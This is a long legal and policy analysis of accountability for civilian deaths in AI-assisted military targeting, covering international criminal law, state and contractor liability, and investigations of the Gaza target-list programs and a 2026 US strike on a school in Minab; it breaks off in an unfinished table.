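Most breaches of these duties are not crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, a conviction requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2008, ICC judges in the case of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui read the crime of attacking civilians as requiring direct intent, meaning the attacker must have aimed at civilians. Under that reading, the officer who approved the strike on the school lacked the required intent, because the officer meant to hit a barracks.

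The Statute treats a mistake of fact as an excuse only if it removes the required state of mind, as it usually does for intentional crimes. According to Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he genuinely believes it is a tank cannot be convicted, even if that belief was grossly negligent.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less lenient when it tried General Stanislav Galić for the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. Its 2003 judgment required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Under that test, an honest but baseless belief might not protect the officer from conviction. Judges also have to infer from the evidence what a defendant believed, and the more absurd the claimed belief, the less likely they are to accept it as honest.

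The tribunal also accepted recklessness, which the Rome Statute generally does not. Its judges had to interpret "wilfully", the word that defines the most serious breaches of Additional Protocol I. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which applies the word to someone who "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, but says that a culpable failure to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment.

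The commentary's definition, read literally, would cover almost everyone who fires a missile, since they all know that a mistake is possible. Courts therefore need a further test, usually whether the risk was unjustifiable. Whether the officer was reckless would depend largely on what they knew about the software. Accepting its proposal without reading it looks reckless if they knew that it regularly mistook schools for barracks, but only careless if all they knew was that no software is perfect.

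National military law can punish carelessness. US courts-martial can try mistaken strikes as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide. In 2002 a US pilot, Harry Schmidt, killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan when he mistook their training exercise for enemy fire and bombed them. Military prosecutors charged him with involuntary manslaughter but later dropped the charge. A general found him guilty of dereliction of duty without a trial, reprimanded him and docked his pay by about $5,700.

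The table applies these standards to five versions of the example.

| What the officer knew and did | International Criminal Court | A court that accepts recklessness | US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the children in the image, understood that it was a school and approved | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty of a serious crime |
| Suspected a school and avoided the folder so as not to find out | Disputed | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
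| Knew the software often mistook schools for barracks and approved without reading | Probably not guilty | Depends on whether the risk was justified | Dereliction, perhaps more |
| Trusted the software and skipped a required check | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Dereliction |
| Did every required check, but the only image was out of date | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The fourth version is probably the most common way for a person to fail in AI-assisted targeting, and only the last column covers it. Whether the officer is held accountable for the strike then depends on their own armed force.

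### The officer's superiors

Suppose the officer's colonel knew that staff were approving targets without reading the details and did nothing. Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes without knowing of them, if the commander should have known. But as Crootof explains, the subordinate's act must itself be a chargeable offence. If the officer was merely careless, no war crime occurred and the colonel is not liable for one.

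The doctrine is even harder to apply if an autonomous weapon made the mistake. A machine can't commit a crime or be punished, and a commander may be unable to stop it in time. The Yugoslavia tribunal also required commanders to have received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof quotes Human Rights Watch asking whether, under this standard, a robot's past unlawful act puts commanders on notice about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model.

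In a Lieber Institute article on accountability for autonomous weapons, Gerald Mako says that command responsibility fails for such weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. Yet he recommends it for commanders who deploy a weapon they knew or should have known was likely to misidentify civilians, which treats the weapon as a subordinate. Existing law offers a simpler charge against a commander who actually knew. Deploying the weapon was the commander's own act, so a prosecutor could allege recklessness, if the court accepts that standard. This charge would not cover a commander who only should have known, so Mako's proposal would need a change in the law.

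### Are a machine's mistakes any different?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally liable, but denies that this is a reason to ban them. He argues that an accountability gap counts against a weapon only if it is larger than the gap when humans do the fighting.

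He then shows how large the existing gap is. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who launched it is not a criminal unless they suspected it might malfunction. The same is true of a soldier whose missile is already in flight when dozens of civilians arrive at the ammunition depot it is aimed at, and of a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral in the honest belief that they are Taliban fighters. In each case a person caused the deaths without the state of mind that a war crime requires, and a court cannot convict the commander of failing to prevent or punish a crime because there was none. Heller concludes that the important question is whether machines will make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

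Autonomous weapons involve many people, which critics often say lets each blame another. Heller replies that this may help prosecutors, since they need only one guilty person. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The programmer who tested the weapon knew about the defect, but the officer who activated it did not. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is less certain than he suggests, because aiding and abetting normally means helping somebody else commit a crime, and the officer committed none. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

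Heller's answer on command responsibility is more convincing. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in Naser Orić's case that prosecutors need not name the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show that those people belonged to a group under the commander's control. Heller argues that autonomy creates a new gap in command responsibility only if someone is guilty, nobody can identify that person, and the person's group is outside every chain of command.

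In a 2025 reply, Marta Bo, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, agrees that people already escape liability for mistakes in war but disputes that this is inevitable. She draws on the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The analyst thinks the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, while the commander trusted the intelligence. Calling the result a mistake can hide the fact that the process was likely to produce it.

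Bo also objects that Heller compares human errors with machine errors, when armed forces mostly use people and software together. An error may begin with whoever labelled the training images and end with an officer who had seconds to decide, so it makes little sense to count it as either human or machine. She also asks how anyone could compare the two error rates when there are no good statistics on how often people misidentify targets.

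Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers. He argues that a state may use such a weapon only in situations where it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects machines to meet this standard sooner at sea and in the air than in dense cities. He grants that people trust machines too readily, but points out that this does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that the danger when it is right is a person overruling it. He does not answer Bo's proposals on criminal law.

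Those proposals would change what a prosecutor has to prove. Bo expects the required state of mind to shift from direct intent towards knowingly taking a risk, and expects more charges for failing to supervise or stop an attack. Courts would also have to decide whether a user "launches" an attack when the software fails, and whether the programmer could have foreseen the result. On this approach, the officer who approved the school as a target without looking might be guilty, but so might a junior operator whose superiors allowed ten seconds for each target. Bo recognizes that such an operator could become a moral crumple zone, as pilots have after some aviation accidents. She knows of no war crimes prosecution involving an AI-enabled targeting system, so she has no cases to test her ideas on.

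Heller is right that replacing a soldier with a machine does not change what a war crime is, so the gap in punishment for any single mistake is about the same whether a soldier or a machine makes it. But he says less about explanation, which is also a form of accountability. An investigator can ask a soldier why he mistook an ambulance for a tank. Heller expects autonomous weapons to leave digital records, but a record of inputs and outputs may not show why a neural network made the same mistake.

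### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes show how the US military has dealt with honest mistakes. People chose the targets in both.

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. Their targeting system pointed them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description from troops on the ground. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. About a minute before firing, they sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it.

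When General Joseph Votel presented the military's investigation in April 2016, he said that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. He said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with measures from counselling to removal from command, but court-martialled none of them. MSF wanted an outside inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under Additional Protocol I, but the commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it.

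Votel's reasoning fits the Rome Statute better than the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, under which the military would also have had to rule out recklessness. A failure to compare two sets of coordinates looks more like negligence than recklessness, but outsiders could judge this only from a heavily redacted report by the military that carried out the strike.

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul that analysts had followed for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. An inquiry by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of law. Said blamed poor communication and confirmation bias (people had interpreted what they saw to fit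 what they already believed). The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, but Said thought an analyst could easily have missed the child at the time. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice, and nobody was punished.

The Kunduz investigation found breaches and led to discipline, while the Kabul inquiry treated a whole day of wrong inferences as an honest mistake. The outcome therefore depends largely on what an inquiry counts as a breach. If a commander may reasonably rely on analysts who reasonably rely on one another, ten people can die without anyone having broken a rule. If software made the first inference, everyone later in the chain would have another source they could reasonably rely on.

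### When the state is liable

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and requires a state that violates the Protocol to pay compensation if the case demands it. In the school example, showing that the force broke its duty to verify the target would be enough to make the state responsible, whether the fault lay with the officer, the analyst or the person who bought the software.

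A navy that launches an anti-ship missile has acted, even if the missile hits a fishing boat that nobody in the navy chose as a target. Mako's Lieber Institute article therefore seems to overstate the difficulty of attributing an autonomous weapon's unpredictable acts to a state. Proving a breach is harder than attributing the strike to the state. If a reasonable mistake doesn't break the rule of distinction, and the crew took every feasible precaution, the navy may have acted lawfully and its state may owe nothing.

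Even families with a strong case may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only with their consent. In 2012 it ruled that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for Nazi war crimes, because a state is immune from foreign courts for what its forces do in war, however serious the violation.

The courts of the state that fired the missile are often no more helpful. In August 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, which the Clinton administration linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner denied both links and sued. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case without deciding who was right, because it considered the choice of target a political question that judges should not decide.

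German judges examined the facts more closely, but the families lost there too. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz after an informant reported, through an intermediary, that only insurgents were present. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. Federal prosecutors closed the criminal case because Klein had believed the report. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the families' compensation claim in 2016, holding that German law on official liability does not cover combat abroad and that Klein had not breached his duties, given what he could have known.

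### When the manufacturer is liable

If a design flaw causes a missile's seeker to misidentify a fishing boat as a corvette, the victims' families might try to sue the seeker's manufacturer. The leading American case on a mistaken missile strike is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of passengers on Iran Air flight 655, which the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, sued the government for negligence and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system over alleged design defects.

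The federal appeals court in California was willing to hear the case but ruled against the families on both claims. US law bars suits against the government over wartime combat, and the judges held that the fighting in the Persian Gulf counted as war although Congress had not declared it. They said the bar applied even if a missile hit the wrong target or those who chose the target acted unwisely.

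The ban on suits did not mention private companies, so the court looked at the ban's purpose. It found that Congress wanted the military to owe no duty of care to people at whom it directs force in combat. Lawsuits against the makers of its weapons would bring that duty back. The judges added that ordinary liability law is unsuitable for war because fear of lawsuits might make sailors too cautious, and because it would be odd to compensate only a few of a war's many innocent victims. Because the case ended there, no court ever decided whether Aegis was defective.

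This reasoning protects companies that have a weaker claim to protection than sailors. A captain with minutes to decide needs freedom to act, but engineers choose a seeker's settings over years and in safety. Liability might make them more careful without making anyone hesitate in battle. But companies would probably pass the cost on to the government, which would indirectly pay for combat deaths that Congress had chosen not to pay for.

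Outside combat, US contractors have a narrower defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product conformed to them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that concealed a seeker's poor test results would not meet the last condition. But if the missile hit the fishing boat in wartime combat, a court that followed *Koohi* would still dismiss the suit.

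The International Criminal Court also cannot try companies, because it has jurisdiction only over people. It could try an executive or an engineer, but prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge.

### Paying without admitting fault

Most victims' families can hope only for a voluntary payment. The US Foreign Claims Act compensates people abroad for harm that American forces cause, but not for harm from combat. Commanders may offer condolence money, usually without admitting fault. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon offered Ahmadi's relatives payments and help moving to the United States.

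The amount of compensation depends partly on who brings the claim. The relatives of the Iran Air passengers lost in the American courts, but Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The US settled in 1996, agreeing to pay $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim, again without admitting liability. A family in Kunduz received a small fraction of that for a mistake the military itself had found unlawful.

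Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, wants to replace such discretion with a right to compensation. She argues that accidents with autonomous weapons are inevitable, that criminal law can't deal with them because nobody acted wilfully, and that states will not ban weapons they find so useful. Courts faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when industrial machinery injured large numbers of people whom nobody had meant to harm. They responded by developing tort law, under which people can claim compensation for civil wrongs. Crootof proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state must pay. She favours strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Her second article, "War Torts" (2022), extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, including those that result from a reasonable mistake.

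States have shown little interest in such schemes. Crootof herself notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on compensation for cross-border environmental damage but brought only a few into force. A rich state might also come to treat compensation for dead civilians as a routine expense. But Crootof would keep criminal prosecution for those who deserve it, and states now pay nothing for many of these deaths.

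Limiting the scheme to autonomous weapons, as in her original proposal, could encourage states to keep using weapons that make more mistakes. Suppose a navy can fire either an older missile that a crew member steers or an autonomous one that mistakenly hits half as many fishing boats. If it has to pay only for the autonomous missile's mistakes, it has a financial reason to keep using the older one. The wider version from 2022 avoids this by making the state pay in both cases, but it would cost far more, and governments would probably resist it more.

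Strict liability could also leave families without an explanation. If the fishermen's relatives only have to prove whose missile it was, the navy can pay them without finding out why the seeker locked onto the wrong vessel. To prevent this, a war torts treaty would have to require an investigation as well as a payment, and the investigators would need the power to read the classified files.

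## Investigations of strikes planned from computer-assisted target lists: Gaza and Minab

Most public evidence about software-assisted target lists comes from Gaza and from Minab, a town in southern Iran. From October 2023, Israeli forces in Gaza used programs that proposed people and buildings to attack. In February 2026, US cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab during a campaign that staff had planned with the Maven Smart System. Neither military has published its files on these strikes, so outsiders know about the decisions largely from anonymous officers and officials.

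### Lavender and Gospel

Two articles by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, *A mass assassination factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024), made the Israeli programs widely known. One of the programs, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a machine of this kind had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas intelligence officers used to find about 50 a year.

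Lavender proposes people as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged about 90 per cent to be correct. The army then let officers rely on the list. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man.

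If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That isn't a count of deaths, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and the error rate came from a sample that may not have been typical. A 20-second check could do little to reduce the number, because it would reveal a woman whom the program had confused with a militant, but not a policeman or rescue worker whose phone contacts resembled a militant's. Misidentification accounts for only some of the civilian deaths, since the officers said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant.

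The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person approves every target, so the dispute is about how much that person checked. The approval records would probably settle it, but the military has not released them, and no public inquiry is known to have connected a particular death with a wrong score.

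No well-known inquiry has traced an artillery strike to software that mistook one object for another. In November 2006, Israeli shells missed an area in Gaza used to launch rockets and killed 19 civilians in the town of Beit Hanoun. The military blamed a rare failure in the fire-control system, and in 2008 its chief lawyer decided not to charge anyone. A UN mission led by Archbishop Desmond Tutu concluded that a war crime remained possible, because only the Israeli military had the facts needed to test its explanation.

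### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. Some of its pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families of the Baluch minority.

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, lessons had already begun when news came that bombs were falling on Tehran. Teachers began calling parents to collect their children, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. At 10:15, state media announced the closure of all schools. Many children were still waiting to go home when the missiles hit, at about 10:45 according to the provincial governor, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited in an earlier report.

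Estimates of the dead range from 157 to at least 175. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks harm to civilians, identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents, and put the total at no more than 168. Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead in the first days, but state media settled on 168. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes to state media a count of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all, but 168 was probably state media's total for all the dead. Airwars' count is the best supported because it is based on identified people, although its researchers had to work from outside Iran.

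Strong evidence contradicts President Trump's initial claim that Iran was to blame. A video verified by The New York Times (2026) shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the conflict that uses Tomahawks. Within two weeks, officials familiar with the Pentagon's preliminary findings told the newspaper that US forces were responsible.

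The missiles also appear to have gone where their crews sent them. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, had worked out the coordinates from data that labelled the school building a military target. The Associated Press reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* that investigators for the United Nations also concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. The strike therefore resulted from a misidentification made before launch.

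### How the school remained a military target

Anyone comparing satellite images could have seen that the building had changed. According to the New York Times analysis, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, nearby watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. It isn't clear exactly when lessons began, but the school operated openly, and Reuters later found it in Iranian business listings.

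In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the internal inquiry, based on interviews with officials directly involved in it. It says the analyst logged remarks about the changes in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Accounts differ on how much the analyst understood. Bloomberg mentions only physical changes to the site, while an official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about new walls would have been a reason to check the site again, but a note identifying a school should have been enough to remove the building from the list, if anyone choosing targets had read it.

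The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier Bloomberg reporting. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The Joint Chiefs' instruction recommends a recheck every five years, so one was due at least once after the walls went up. The failure was therefore probably more than a missed recheck: either the reviewers used old images, or their findings never reached the database.

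The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, sent Centcom its record of the building, which still had the old military label. Officers there were supposed to check ageing DIA records against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators still did not know why nobody had done so. A change of priorities may be part of the reason. The DIA had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, so analysts had little reason to maintain records on the navy before Trump made it a main target of the war.

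### Warnings, vetting and the first day

Some of the people involved may have known that the record was old. The New Arab reported in July that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and senior officers ignored them for "expediency". The sources said this led directly to the strike, but no official has confirmed their account on the record. The warnings may not have been specific to the Minab building. If the same warning appeared on hundreds of entries, officers would have known that the list contained errors but had no reason to suspect this entry in particular.

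Vetting, an optional step, was designed for this problem. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip the step for the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article, Albergotti (2026) reports former officers' accounts that reviewers would also normally look at a planned target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could have software compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but the former officers did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison. The commander has to explain why if Centcom skipped vetting, but most of the explaining falls to the agencies if Centcom requested it and they confirmed that the target was a barracks.

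The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had only days to assess and approve them, according to The New Indian Express's summary of the investigation. A single team working continuously for three days would have had about four minutes for each target. Centcom had many people working in parallel, so they presumably had longer, but finding recent images of a target and asking another agency about them could easily take more time than was available.

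The need for speed is a weaker excuse here than in air defence, because the United States chose when to start the war and the building was a fixed target. Analysts could have checked it in any of the preceding nine years, and commanders could have left out targets that nobody had checked recently. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career. By 2017, after years of military focus on counterterrorism, he could hardly find people to do the work.

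### What Maven did

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether artificial intelligence was to blame, thought it unlikely, and regarded the strike as a common human error. A week later, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the thousands of analysts who compile target lists. They said that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was fixed and had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. This argument is a prediction, because nobody used AI in this way before the strike, although researchers later tried AI models on images of the school.

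By September, officials involved in the inquiry were attributing a larger role in the strike to Maven. They told Bloomberg, in a story published in the Los Angeles Times, that the Minab site went into Maven with its classification uncorrected and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the system's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

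Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that military users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The false record was years old and came from people, so Maven did not create the mistake. But staff could have caught it at several later stages, and may have missed it because they believed the software was checking for old data. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the data was current. Palantir's reply does not settle whether its product encouraged that belief, because a screen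 can make a ten-year-old record look as reliable as one from last week even if the contract is accurate.

The account from CNN's sources reflects worse on Centcom. If the platform was already displaying warnings about old intelligence, staff had no reason to assume that a target was safe because no warning appeared. The two reports could concern different software, since CNN's sources apparently did not say that the platform was Maven, or different people, with junior staff trusting the system while senior officers overrode its warnings. Only the full inquiry could show which. Over-reliance on Maven suggests poor training and careless design, while overriding warnings suggests that somebody knowingly took a risk.

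The role of the language model Claude is also uncertain. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets and helps officers identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude proposed the school. According to Air Force Times, Maven's measured accuracy at recognising objects is about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That difference probably did not affect this strike, because no one has reported that Maven classified the building from an image.

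Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that people make the final decisions about what to attack, and no published account contradicts him. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders would normally review a target like this one. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. The extra reviewers offered little protection because they all started from the same record. Human approval would have helped only if someone had consulted a source outside the database.

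### The people who were no longer there

Specialists in protecting civilians might have consulted such sources. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to map where civilians live and work near a target, estimate who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. According to Allam (2026), in the ProPublica article *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the Pentagon launched this programme in 2022 and ended it in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

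None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg attributed this to the shortage of staff and a decision to leave the remaining specialists out of the planning. The specialists' review was never mandatory, but it had become routine.

The cuts may also have affected the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the list. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. Including the school on it could have stopped the strike even if the main database still described the site as a barracks, provided somebody compared the two.

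The cuts to the civilian-protection teams removed a chance of catching the error, but nobody can say how good that chance was. One former official told the Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. At a press conference on 2 March, two days after the strike, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", as The Intercept (2026) reported. But the false record went uncorrected from 2019 to 2025, including the years when the teams were at full strength. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether a review by the team would have raised doubts about the site.

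### Mistake or war crime

Within days of the first leaks, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which breaks the law of war even if nobody meant to hit a school. It wanted the United States to publish its findings, compensate the victims and discipline or prosecute those responsible. It left open whether anyone had committed a crime, which in its view would require proof that they acted deliberately or recklessly.

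The first of these claims is hard to dispute on the reported facts. Checking a satellite image from the past nine years was feasible, and the building was close enough to a base that a mistake there was a real possibility. Under the rules on state responsibility, this breach alone would require the United States to make reparation.

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission called it an indiscriminate attack and said the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It considered this recklessness, not just negligence. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

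"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission could not read the Pentagon's files. The mission also attributed awareness of the risk to the United States as a whole, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person was aware of it. The analyst who knew in 2019 that the site had changed did not order the strike, and the commanders who ordered it may never have heard of the analyst's note. Combining their knowledge may be fair when judging a state, but it cannot establish any individual's guilt.

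If CNN's sources are right, some senior officers could face prosecution because they knew that records were old and could have ordered a check. Whether this counts as recklessness depends on how dangerous it is to rely on an old record. Suppose one old record in fifty describes a building that has since become civilian. An officer who approves 300 such records unchecked should expect about six civilian buildings among the targets, without knowing which ones, although the risk for any single building is 2 per cent. A court would have to decide whether to judge the officer by the risk for a single building or for the whole list, and existing case law on mistaken strikes offers little guidance.

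The Reuters report also states that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This claim needs caution because other published accounts do not mention a commander. They describe a planned strike on a naval facility that had been in the database for years. If officers expected a commander there, they would have had a separate piece of recent intelligence to verify, and the old record would explain less of the error.

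Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said in November that Iran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries and was considering the International Criminal Court, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which relayed Iranian state television. The lawsuits face the obstacles that defeated earlier claimants, namely immunity in foreign courts and American judges' reluctance to review wartime targeting. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member of the International Criminal Court, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction by a declaration. That would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, and the same UN mission found that they had committed crimes against humanity against protesters. The court's prosecutors would also have to prove intent.

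### The report that stayed in the Pentagon

The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and gave it to a general from outside Centcom. He submitted his findings to Centcom in April, according to CNN sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official told CNN that the delay after April was due to the need to study mistakes going back years. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

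Centcom also restricted who could see the evidence. CNN's sources said that only a few officers had access to the interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. The military had carried out the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which DIA analysts normally examine all available intelligence about a strike. One source said that this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another suggested a political motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director was later fired. Both sources were anonymous, and both explanations may be true.

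In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was still going on. The elections passed without the report's release. On 22 November, the Russian regional site 72news.ru, drawing on The Atlantic, reported in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) that the Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike. The situation had apparently not changed by early December.

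Congress has tried to obtain the report through letters and legislation. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth in March to ask about the use of AI and a possible war-crimes inquiry, and more than 70 wrote again in October. Some Republicans are also dissatisfied. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, said Congress had not received enough information. In June, senators added a clause to the annual defence authorisation bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submits the report, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) and *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (ABC News, 2026).

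The House version of the bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the Pentagon could delay the deadline by saying that the investigation is continuing. The report may also remain secret, in which case lawmakers would learn what happened but the families would not. The Senate's threat to restrict travel money avoids the first problem because it keeps pressure on Hegseth until he delivers the report.

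Neither clause was law in early December. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final text, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reported that Hegseth remained in office and that Trump publicly defended him on 3 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and will then be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. The Pentagon could still resist by citing classified information.

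Centcom and Palantir have made changes without publicly explaining what went wrong. Cooper told Congress that his command was working to reduce harm to civilians, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies. Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. If so, the Minab record was not the only faulty one, and it was technically possible to build the check that Centcom staff reportedly thought they had before the war.

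### Who has answered

The table shows where the investigations stood in early December 2026. The evidence of what people knew comes mainly from unnamed officials, and any disciplinary action may have remained secret.

| Who | What they reportedly knew | What they could have done | How they have answered in public |
|---|---|---|---|
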